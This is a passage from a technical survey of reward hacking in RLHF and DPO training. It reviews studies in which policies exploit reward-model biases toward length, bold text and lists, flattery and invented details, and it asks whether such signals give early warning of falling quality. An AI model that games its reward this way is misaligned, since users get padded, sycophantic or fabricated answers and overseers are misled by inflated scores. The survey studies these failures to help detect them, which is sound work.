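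Another experiment is strong evidence that PPO itself did not cause the growth in length. It used a reward model trained for harmlessness, which slightly preferred shorter answers because a refusal is often harmless. PPO did not make answers longer with this reward model. The outputs still eventually began to look strange, which a monitor that tracked only growth in length would have missed.

### When the judge also likes long answers

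Length was good evidence that the reward gains were shallow, but not that quality was falling, since the simulated judges preferred the trained policies on all three datasets. When the researchers extended some runs to 400 steps, at least twice the usual number, they generally saw no further improvement but reported no decline.

As they acknowledged, their judges may have been biased toward length too. *AlpacaEval*, a benchmark on which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a baseline model, has the same problem. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) still uses. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices, with separate terms for the quality of the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

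log-odds of winning = quality term + length term

If the quality term is 0.2 and the length term is 0.8, the log-odds are 1.0 and the model wins 73% of the time. With the length term set to zero, the estimated win rate for equally long answers is 55%. Rankings based on the corrected win rate agree better with human rankings.

Correcting for length can also remove real improvements. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides what judges reward into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. Answers with more information tended to win unless they were undesirable in other ways. If a policy's answers grow longer because they contain more information, comparing them at equal length understates the improvement.

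Scores from a judge that isn't corrected for length bias can hide a large decline in quality. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a reward model whose scores closely followed response length. By step 60, the policy was writing up to the 1,024-token limit.

| | Before training | After training |
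|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 194 words | 710 words |
| GPT-4's rating, out of 5 | 3.59 | 3.99 |
| Human rating, out of 5 | 3.21 | 2.55 |

Four of the researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. They found the long answers wordy and incomplete. In this case a word count would have been more informative than GPT-4's ratings. Because people rated only the finished model, we don't know whether the answers became too long before they became worse.

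Formatting would have been a misleading warning sign in the same experiment. Human raters preferred the policy trained with PrefBERT, a different reward model, over all the other 3-billion-parameter models. It averaged only 258 words per answer, but 81% of its answers used structured formatting, compared with 67% for the wordy policy and 29% for the original model.

### Length and quality through a training run

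In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured length and quality at successive checkpoints. They scored answers against a rubric for each prompt, such as a list of facts that a good medical answer should contain, instead of using a reward model. A language model called the verifier checked which criteria each answer met, and the policy earned points for them. About 90% of the points were for including something and 9% for avoiding errors or other faults, so writing more was an obvious way to score higher.

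The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. These are the results for the strong verifier:

| Training step | HealthBench score | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.212 | 2,067 |
| 75 | 0.252 | 2,692 |
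| 175 | 0.278 | 3,037 |
| 275 | 0.300 | 3,254 |
| 375 | 0.314 | 3,400 |
| 425 | 0.313 | 3,470 |
| Final | 0.308 | 3,444 |

Answer length and quality rose together for 375 steps. A developer who stopped training when answers had grown by 30% would have stopped at step 75 and missed more than half of the improvement in quality.

With the weak verifier, the HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the verifier's scores kept rising. Answers to the study's medical prompts grew to 4.1 times their original length in this run and 2.8 times in the strong-verifier run. An alarm set at three times the original length would have gone off only in the weak-verifier run.

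The same alarm would have failed on science questions. Answers grew 2.4 times with the weak verifier and 1.6 times with the strong one. In the weak run, quality as judged by a panel of three much stronger models stopped improving after step 250. But answers in that run had grown less than those in the strong medical run, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also have flagged the strong medical run. These totals also don't show how much of the growth came before quality peaked.

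Whether the strong medical run was healthy depends on how one measures quality. When the three panel models compared its final answers with the original model's without a rubric, they preferred the original's on 78% of prompts. On average, they rated the final answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 1.02 points lower for overall quality. By this measure, the growing length was a sign of damage.

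The judges' instructions may have made the decline look worse than it was. Judges had to rate conciseness and base the factual rating on the number of errors, so a longer answer would score lower even if the same fraction of its claims were wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt across checkpoints, answers that met more of the criteria for including content had more false claims, but the fraction of false claims was essentially unchanged. Readers who want a complete answer could reasonably prefer the longer one, though it is worse for anyone who might act on any single false claim.

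A signal that did not measure style worked better. The researchers had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then calculated the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It needs no outside judge, but it requires a rubric for each prompt, so it would not work for ordinary preference tuning.

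### When growth in length accompanies real damage

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) provides the clearest link between length and damage. They trained a reward to distinguish GPT-5.1's sample answers from a policy's answers, using eight features that included length. From the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B model, they trained one policy with this reward frozen and another with the reward repeatedly refitted to the policy's latest answers. They measured win rates against the original Qwen model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

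| Policy | Mean length late in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, before reinforcement learning | – | 79.0% |
| Frozen reward | 1,480 tokens | 58.1% |
| Refitted reward | about 648 tokens | 85.8% |
| Frozen reward without the length feature | – | 83.7% |

Taking length out of the frozen reward prevented the damage, which is good evidence that length caused it. The sample answers averaged 532 tokens, so the damaged policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the ones it was supposed to imitate. This fits the idea that developers should watch for answers longer than those in the training data. But the test was easy, because the researchers had given the reward an explicit length feature. They also report win rates only for the final policies, so we can't measure lead time.

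Other runs show the same combination with less evidence about the cause. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on science rubrics. A stronger judge's score peaked near step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600. Late in training, every answer reached the length limit, and most were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. Once answers reach the limit, their length can't show whether the policy is still getting worse. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), a PPO policy's win rate fell sharply late in training. Limiting response length made training more stable but reduced the gains.

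Answers also commonly grow longer without getting worse. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while substantially improving chat quality. A modified reward raised the model's score on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no net change in length. Even in that run, answers grew longer before they shortened again, so an early alarm based on length would have been false.

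Reasoning models complicate the measurement because they write out their reasoning before they answer. In the training of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), responses quickly became longer, but most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the reward model did not receive. The developers therefore did not consider the growth reward hacking. A monitor should count the tokens in the reasoning and the answer separately.

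A sudden fall in length can also indicate failure. In one run in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), mean length fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and the policy finished with lower scores than before training. In separate tests of many verifiers on legal and finance questions, answers grew to about 4,900 tokens with every verifier, roughly double their starting length or more. The researchers could not tell whether the extra text was useful.

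## Response length under direct preference optimization

The policies in the previous section learned from an outside score, such as a reward model, a formula or a verifier. Standard DPO has no such score, and the policy writes no new responses during training. DPO still shows signs of reward hacking, since it makes answers longer and quality can rise and then fall.

### The reward inside the policy

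DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Working backward gives the reward for which a trained policy would be the best one:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The implicit reward of a response is positive if training made the response more likely and negative if training made it less likely. The full expression for the reward has another term, which is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels when two responses are compared. DPO trains the policy the way developers train a reward model, by putting the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses into the Bradley-Terry formula.

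The value of β determines how far the policy must move from its starting point to reach a given reward margin. A margin of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the preferred response beats the rejected one. To reach that margin at β = 0.5, training must multiply the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's by about seven. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

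DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair, which leaves the policy a lot of freedom. Suppose people are evenly split between answers A and B, which were equally likely before training. A policy that gives each answer half the time fits the data perfectly, but so does one that makes both equally rare and nearly always gives answer C, which nobody compared with anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to explain how DPO can produce responses, some of them very long, that are unlike any in its data.

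### A peak after 180 updates

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models, an open family from 2023, to summarize Reddit posts. They used three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters), seven values of β and 92,000 preference pairs. They also compared three objectives, which differ in how they penalize the gap u between the implicit rewards of the winner and loser:

| Objective | Penalty for a gap of u |
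|---|---|
| DPO | −log of the Bradley-Terry probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) |
| IPO | (u − 1)² |
| SLiC | 1 − u if u is below 1, otherwise 0 |

GPT-4 compared the policy's summaries with human-written ones on 256 posts held out from training, and the share of comparisons the policy won served as the measure of quality. Under all three objectives, this win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. IPO, the only objective that penalizes a gap for being too wide, overoptimized the least. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to this.

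The runs with the loosest KL limits peaked after about 25% of one epoch (a single pass through the data). At 128 pairs per update, that is about 180 updates, the first 150 of which were learning-rate warmup. The timing is approximate because the researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, but a warning would have had to come very early to be useful.

Developers normally watch the training loss and the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response, but among models of the same size, neither had a clear relationship with the win rate.

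### How much of the implicit reward is length

To measure reliance on length, Rafailov and colleagues had each policy write summaries for held-out posts and fitted this regression:

log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) = γ · (length of y) + error

The left side is the implicit reward divided by β, and γ is the average increase per extra token. They fitted a separate regression for each model size and checkpoint and recorded R², the share of the variation in implicit reward that length explains.

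R² was much higher for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. At every model size, it was also higher at small KL budgets, when the policy had not moved far from its starting point.

Park, Ermon and colleagues had earlier run the same kind of regression on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers the policies wrote, but little or none on answers from the preference data. A developer who looked for length bias only in the preference data would therefore have missed it. The 30% to 46% range corresponds to a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68, close to what Singhal and colleagues found for separate reward models, although Singhal's team compared answers to the same prompt.

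Part of this correlation may come from how implicit reward is calculated. The log ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens. When the policy wrote the response, the terms average above zero because the policy tends to choose tokens that training has made more likely. Longer answers therefore tend to get higher implicit rewards even if training never favored length. This effect should grow as the policy moves away from its starting point, so it does not easily explain why R² was highest at small KL budgets.

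### Whether simple features come first

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy relies more on simple features when its capacity is limited, either by a small model or a small KL budget. They cite earlier research in which algorithms like DPO learned features in an order that depended on how simple and how common the features were. Length is both simple and common, so on this view a policy with limited capacity learns length first, and learns subtler differences between good and bad answers only when it has more capacity.

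A dialogue experiment by Park and colleagues provides some evidence about the order of events. They trained one policy with standard DPO for two epochs and tested it along the way. Within the first 10% of the first epoch, its answers became almost twice as long as the starting policy's, and its win rate peaked. After that, length and KL kept rising but the win rate did not improve. The researchers suspect that the policy quickly learned to write longer answers, which GPT-4 tends to favor as a judge, and then failed to learn more complex features. If so, part of the early rise in win rate came from GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

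In that run, a developer who stopped training when a length alarm went off would have stopped at about the right time. But the alarm would have given no advance warning, because length and the win rate rose together, and the win rate then leveled off instead of clearly falling. The evidence is also limited to a single run with one value of β.

The regression results are less encouraging for monitoring. Across model sizes, a higher R² went with more overoptimization, as a warning sign should. Across KL budgets, the relationship was reversed, with R² highest at small budgets and quality declining at large ones. If R² also falls as KL grows within a run, an alarm set to detect rising reliance on length would miss the decline. An alarm based on a high early value might do better, but neither paper tests whether R² early in a run predicts a later fall in quality. Without that test, the idea that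 these policies learned simple features first is plausible, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to forecast a decline in quality.

### What happens when training corrects for length

Park and colleagues also changed the DPO objective to discourage long answers. They subtracted α points of reward per token and repeated the DPO derivation, which gives this loss for each pair:

−log σ( r(winner) − r(loser) + α · (length of winner − length of loser) )

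Here r is the implicit reward and σ(u) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of u. Suppose α is 0.01 and the winner is 50 tokens longer than the loser. The length term is then 0.5, so the formula gives the winner a 62% chance of being preferred before training. Because length already accounts for part of the win, the pair has less influence on training. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, its chance starts at 38% and the pair has more influence.

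The preference data only slightly favored longer answers. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summarization data. Standard DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The correction kept lengths much closer to the starting policy's. At the same average length as standard runs with a strict KL limit, corrected runs with looser limits had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summarization. Their KL was also significantly higher, so two policies can write answers of the same length even though one has moved much further from its starting point.

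In the two-epoch dialogue experiment, the corrected policy improved throughout. It finished with a higher win rate than standard DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. If this result held generally, suppressing the extra length would also prevent the loss of quality.

The length correction's benefit in dialogue did not hold in the later summarization experiments. Rafailov and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the earlier study, applied the correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model across a range of KL budgets. Quality still rose and then fell, and they write that the correction "might even exacerbate" overoptimization. The corrected policies did better in comparisons that adjusted for length, but worse than standard DPO at small KL budgets. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because they come from different datasets and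 the dialogue result rests on one KL setting. But the summarization result is enough to show that normal response lengths do not mean a run is safe, since a developer using the correction could see them while quality declined.

Preference data can contain several biases at once. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested this by adding signatures to chatbot answers and simulating 60 annotators who tended to favor certain kinds of names. When two answers were equally good, an annotator would choose the one with the favored kind of name about 73% of the time on average. DPO raised that kind's share of signatures from 50% to 96%. The names carried two biases, one about gender and one about race. When the researchers corrected for only one, the other remained in the policy, along with part of the one they had corrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a related problem in reinforcement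 learning, where penalizing one feature can push optimization onto another.

### Newer and larger models

DPO still overoptimizes in more recent models. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same kind of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A modified loss prevented this decline but produced almost no improvement, with the win rate staying between 50% and 51% throughout.

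Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped significantly. They report this for all their base models, one of which had 34 billion parameters and the rest 7 or 8 billion. Stopping at the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs gave a worse policy than the best one available. Win rates peaked much later than in the Pythia experiments, so a developer cannot assume that quality will peak at any particular fraction of an epoch.

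Another easily measured signal is whether DPO lowers the probability of the preferred responses in its own training data, which it often does. In Pipano and colleagues' experiment, 99.6% of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. This decline starts early and persists, but treating it as a warning sign would also produce false warnings during healthy training, because Rafailov and colleagues found that quality at first improves as these probabilities fall.

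Neither Pipano and colleagues nor Barla and colleagues measured reliance on length, and none of these newer studies repeated the regression. The nearest comparison is *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, by Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024). For each pair of responses, they gave less weight to the longer one's tokens past the length of the shorter one. They then searched for the discount that produced the best policy and called it the model's length sensitivity. A value of 0 is standard DPO, and a value of 1 ignores the extra tokens. The lengths below are for standard DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

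| Model | Length sensitivity | Mean tokens before DPO | Mean tokens after DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 0.7 | 452 | 487 | 8% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.5 | 326 | 393 | 21% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.4 | 373 | 437 | 17% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that more capable models are less sensitive to length. The largest model here was the oldest and weakest, so capability seems to matter more than the number of parameters. This agrees with the Pythia results and suggests that the length signal may weaken as models improve. But the model most sensitive to length had the smallest growth in length, perhaps because its answers were already long. Three models from different families are too few to settle the question, and the best discount is only an indirect measure of what a model learned from length.

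The extra length was mostly unhelpful in these models. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the discount reduced the mean from 393 tokens to 308 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 40.2% to 44.0%. The direction of the change can also depend on the prompts. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers became longer on AlpacaEval 2 but shorter on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, where the mean fell from 359 tokens to 321. Monitoring only one kind of prompt could therefore be misleading.

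Length bias also persists in newer preference data. Ferrara and colleagues used DPO to train models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on about 31,000 judgments from 227 real annotators, and both models' answers became longer. Their method estimates how much annotators favor longer answers and keeps that preference out of the policy's reward. It removed about half of the lengthening without reducing judged quality.

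Some developers now correct for length by default. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with a version of DPO that averages the log ratio over a response's tokens instead of summing it. When training includes this correction, stable response lengths may only mean that the correction is working.

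## Lists, bold text and other preferences found in reward models

The signals in the last two sections appear only after a training run has started. A developer who trains a separate reward model can look for trouble earlier by testing which features the model favors before any policy learns from it. The test would show which habits to expect in the policy and, if harmless and harmful preferences tend to occur together, how much those habits should worry the developer.

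### Testing one format at a time

Counting how often a format appears in winning responses is not enough to show that people prefer it. In about 50,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, 7.6% of winning responses and 4.5% of losing ones contained bold text. But the winning responses were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160, so people may have chosen them for their content rather than the bold text.

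Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, isolated the effect of format by taking responses that used a given format and removing only the format. They then had several preference models choose between the two versions. With 200 pairs per format, a model that ignored the format would choose the formatted version about half the time, give or take seven percentage points. The table shows how often five of the models chose it.

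| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, used as a judge | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

All five reward models strongly favored bold text, but they differed in nearly all their other preferences. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of a response separately, showed no preference for or against lists and gave lower scores to responses with links. OffsetBias-RM, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several known biases, favored lists more strongly than the original did.

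Formatting can outweigh content when a model compares answers. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of a building's shadow length and ranked the more rigorous one higher. When Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other solution in bold, GPT-4 ranked that one first. Both solutions would have given the user the right answer, but a reward model with this weakness could also rank a well-formatted wrong answer above a plain correct one.

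### How little data it takes

To find out how much biased data it takes to create such a preference, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons from the public UltraFeedback dataset and deleted those that contained the format they were testing. They then added a few artificial pairs in which a response with the format beat the same response without it, and trained a reward model on the resulting data.

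| Artificial pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest set, at most about 100 pairs, was enough to turn the reward model's indifference to lists into a clear preference for them. These pairs probably have an unusually strong effect because the two responses differ only in format, so nothing else can explain the label. In ordinary data, the preferred response differs from the rejected one in many ways, so an equally small skew toward lists might have less effect.

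Small skews in the training data are evidently a poor substitute for testing the trained reward model, because they don't always predict its preferences. Emojis and exclamation marks were slightly less common in the winning responses of FsfairX's training data than in the losing ones, and FsfairX favored responses without them, as the data would suggest. The preferences of Zephyr, a DPO model that the researchers scored by its implicit reward, ran opposite to its data. Bold text was slightly more common among the winning responses, but Zephyr chose the bold version only 37.5% of the time. Exclamation marks were slightly less common among the winners, but Zephyr chose the version with them 72% of the time.

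### From the reward model to the policy

The implanted preferences carried over to policies. With best-of-n sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model biased toward both formats, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% at n = 1 to 51.9% at n = 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without artificial pairs, so its weak preference for bold, barely distinguishable from chance in the paired test, may still have influenced which answers were selected.

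Training had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model that rarely used bold text and trained it against the same doubly biased reward model in three ways. Offline DPO used one batch of responses from the starting policy. Iterative DPO used fresh responses from the updated policy in each of three rounds, and PPO used fresh responses throughout training. The last two columns of the table give the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K math problems.

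| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

The methods that kept sampling from the current policy exploited the bias far more, presumably because they could reinforce each new bold phrase as it appeared. A test of the reward model correctly predicted the direction of the change, but the size of the change depended on the training method.

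This experiment is evidence against using formatting as a warning sign. Bold text increased about seventyfold in the iterative DPO run, which also had the best scores on both benchmarks. The PPO run lost 3.3 points on GSM8K with slightly less bold text. Another PPO model, which other researchers had trained from the same starting point with a different reward model, used bold in only 7.9% of its answers and lost 2.8 points. Scores on a harder math test and a coding test changed by less than 1.5 points in all three of Zhang and colleagues' runs. Bold text may have inflated the gains on AlpacaEval 2, since GPT-4 is the judge and also favors it, but this bias does not affect GSM8K.

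### Comparing reward models with people

A preference for lists is a flaw only if people don't share it, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares reward models with human judges on the same edited responses. The researchers tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each, they gathered 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature while keeping the content the same. GPT-4o then rewrote the exaggerated answer to remove the feature. Comparing these two versions is fairer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because both contain whatever quirks GPT-4o adds when rewriting.

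Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For each feature, the researchers calculated skew, the share of pairs in which a model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the human majority disagree. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them often. If people and a reward model each chose the flattering version half the time, but for unrelated reasons, they would disagree on half the pairs.

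The four reward models tested were all trained on the same preference data. They preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) was only around 15%. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, so the models matched the human majority about as often as chance would. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse than a specific one.

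The features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Exaggerating a feature therefore tended to raise a response's score while making people slightly less likely to choose it. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in choices, so the features were a substantial influence but far from the only one. The averages don't show that people liked lists but disliked vagueness.

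Someone monitoring a policy for exploitation learns more from how the reward model's preferences differ from people's than from the reward model's preferences alone. A policy that starts to write more lists may be learning what people want, whereas one that becomes vaguer or fills its answers with jargon is more likely to be exploiting the reward model. However, vagueness is harder to measure than the number of bullet points.

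Language models used as judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who used such a judge to measure true quality could easily miss a rise in flattery.

### What biases remain in strong reward models

Later reward models have improved on some of these points and overcorrected on others. *One Bias After Another* tested five, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Only the oldest, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, preferred long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalized length instead and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy trained against such a model might fail by becoming too brief, which monitoring only for increases in answer length would not detect.

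All five models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others direct. The models' accuracy at picking the correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct one was hedged. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the one that sounded certain higher.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers took only questions that a reward model already answered correctly, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the reward model switched to it. They also tested for a subtler bias toward the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, they measured how much more probable a response was under that model than under the others, and correlated this with the reward. The table gives the average size of the ten correlations.

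| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Average correlation with model style |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 0.10 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 0.09 |

The average correlations for style are small, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude with some individual language models, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how it ranked responses. A policy could therefore gain some reward by imitating a favored model's phrasing, and readers might notice only that its phrasing had changed.

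Other recent work also found that the problem persists. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested five reward models on comparisons in which style conflicted with the human choice. The models matched the human choice 32.8% of the time on average, which is well below chance, though the test deliberately consists of hard cases. Written principles do not necessarily prevent these biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to preferences that a Gemma model gave while following the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward model still rewarded it.

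### Searching for unknown biases

All of these tests require someone to suspect a bias first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models do the suspecting. Their search worked as follows:

1. Several open models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads the answers and scores and proposes features that might explain the high scores.
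3. Another model rewrites answers to add each feature and changes as little else as possible. The reward model and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compare the versions with and without it.
4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, generates variations on them, and tests again.

The researchers ran this on Skywork-V2-8B, the leaderboard-topping reward model called Skywork-Llama-8B above. Seven of the 20 topics they covered produced a total of 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts with both the reward model and the judge.

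The strangest finding was that extra spaces between words raised the reward on questions about political events and politicians, which a developer would probably not think to check. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the search tested spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward by 0.40 points. Doubled words lowered it by 0.76. Extra spaces raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge almost never preferred triple spaces.

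On questions about plausible events that never happened, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with made-up quotations from named officials. The researchers then tested a broader feature they had written themselves: specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of comparisons.

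Biases also depended on the prompt. Across a broad mix of prompts, bold was the only one of seven formats that Skywork-V2-8B favored, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favored lists. An audit on general prompts would have missed this. Similarly, a monitor that averaged over all prompts might miss lists becoming more common in one kind of answer.

The search starts from features that already appear in sampled answers, so it can miss others if a policy drifts toward text that no current model writes. Wang and colleagues tested only Skywork-V2 reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applied another automated method to an older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six potential weaknesses, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language.

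### Whether harmless and harmful preferences go together

Skywork-V2-8B rewards a harmless quirk, triple spaces, and a harmful behavior, inventing facts. This one example shows that the two flaws can occur together, but not that one predicts the other. A stylistic artifact would be useful as a warning only if reward models with stronger preferences for harmless features also had stronger preferences for harmful ones.

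Even within Skywork-V2-8B, the harmless flaw would probably be a poor warning of the harmful one. By the exp(r/β) rule for the best policy under a KL penalty, a bonus of 0.41 points at β = 0.1 makes triple spacing about 60 times as likely relative to normal spacing, so a habit that began in one answer per million would rise to only about 60 per million. A bonus of 2.52 points multiplies the odds of false details by nearly 90 billion. Models also invent things without being rewarded for it. Unsupported quotations from officials appeared in 1.6% of the answers that Wang and colleagues sampled on made-up events, while triple spaces appeared in none of the answers on politics. The exact factors depend on β and on how a developer scales the reward, but fabrication has a larger bonus and is more common to begin with. A developer waiting for odd spacing might never see it, and the researchers caution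 that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

The table in *One Bias After Another* allows a rough check, not made in the paper, of whether reward models that are more sensitive to model style (a largely harmless bias) also side more with mistaken users (sycophancy, a harmful one). Across the five models, the rank correlation between the two is −0.1, and AllenAI-Llama-8B was the second most sycophantic but the least sensitive to style. A preference for long answers is also a poor guide to sycophancy. DeBERTa had this preference and was the most sycophantic, but AllenAI-Llama-8B was nearly as sycophantic without it. Five models, three of them from the same developer, are far too few to rule out a relationship. Dozens of reward models are publicly available, though, and scoring a few hundred edited pairs with each would take little compute because it requires no policy training.

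The other studies don't establish whether these biases occur together in the same reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports averages over four reward models trained on the same data. The list of known biases in *Reward Bias Substitution* comes from separate studies of different models. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that even two formatting preferences need not occur together, since ArmoRM nearly always chose bold text but showed no preference about lists.

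Reward models' biases toward length, format and sycophancy plausibly share a cause. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) traces them to preference data in which these features are correlated with winning. But the biases can differ in strength, because a dataset can favor lists heavily and flattery hardly at all, depending on who wrote the responses and who judged them. On this account, a strong preference for lists is a reason to test for sycophancy but is not itself evidence of it.

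Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about policies. They used GRPO to train two policies against RM-Mistral-7B, the reward model in which *RewardExplainer* found a preference for redundant elaboration, and had Claude Sonnet 5 score the policies' answers before and after training.

| Policy | Mean words | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
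| Qwen3-4B | 274 to 331 | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 4.24 to 4.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 301 to 318 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.11 | 3.85 to 4.02 |

Both policies became wordier, as one would have predicted from an audit of the reward model, and both became more sycophantic. Qwen3-4B's verbosity rose far more than Llama-3.2-3B's, but its sycophancy rose less. An alarm that ignored small increases in length could easily have flagged Qwen3-4B and missed Llama-3.2-3B, whose sycophancy score nearly doubled while its answers grew by only 17 words.

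## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

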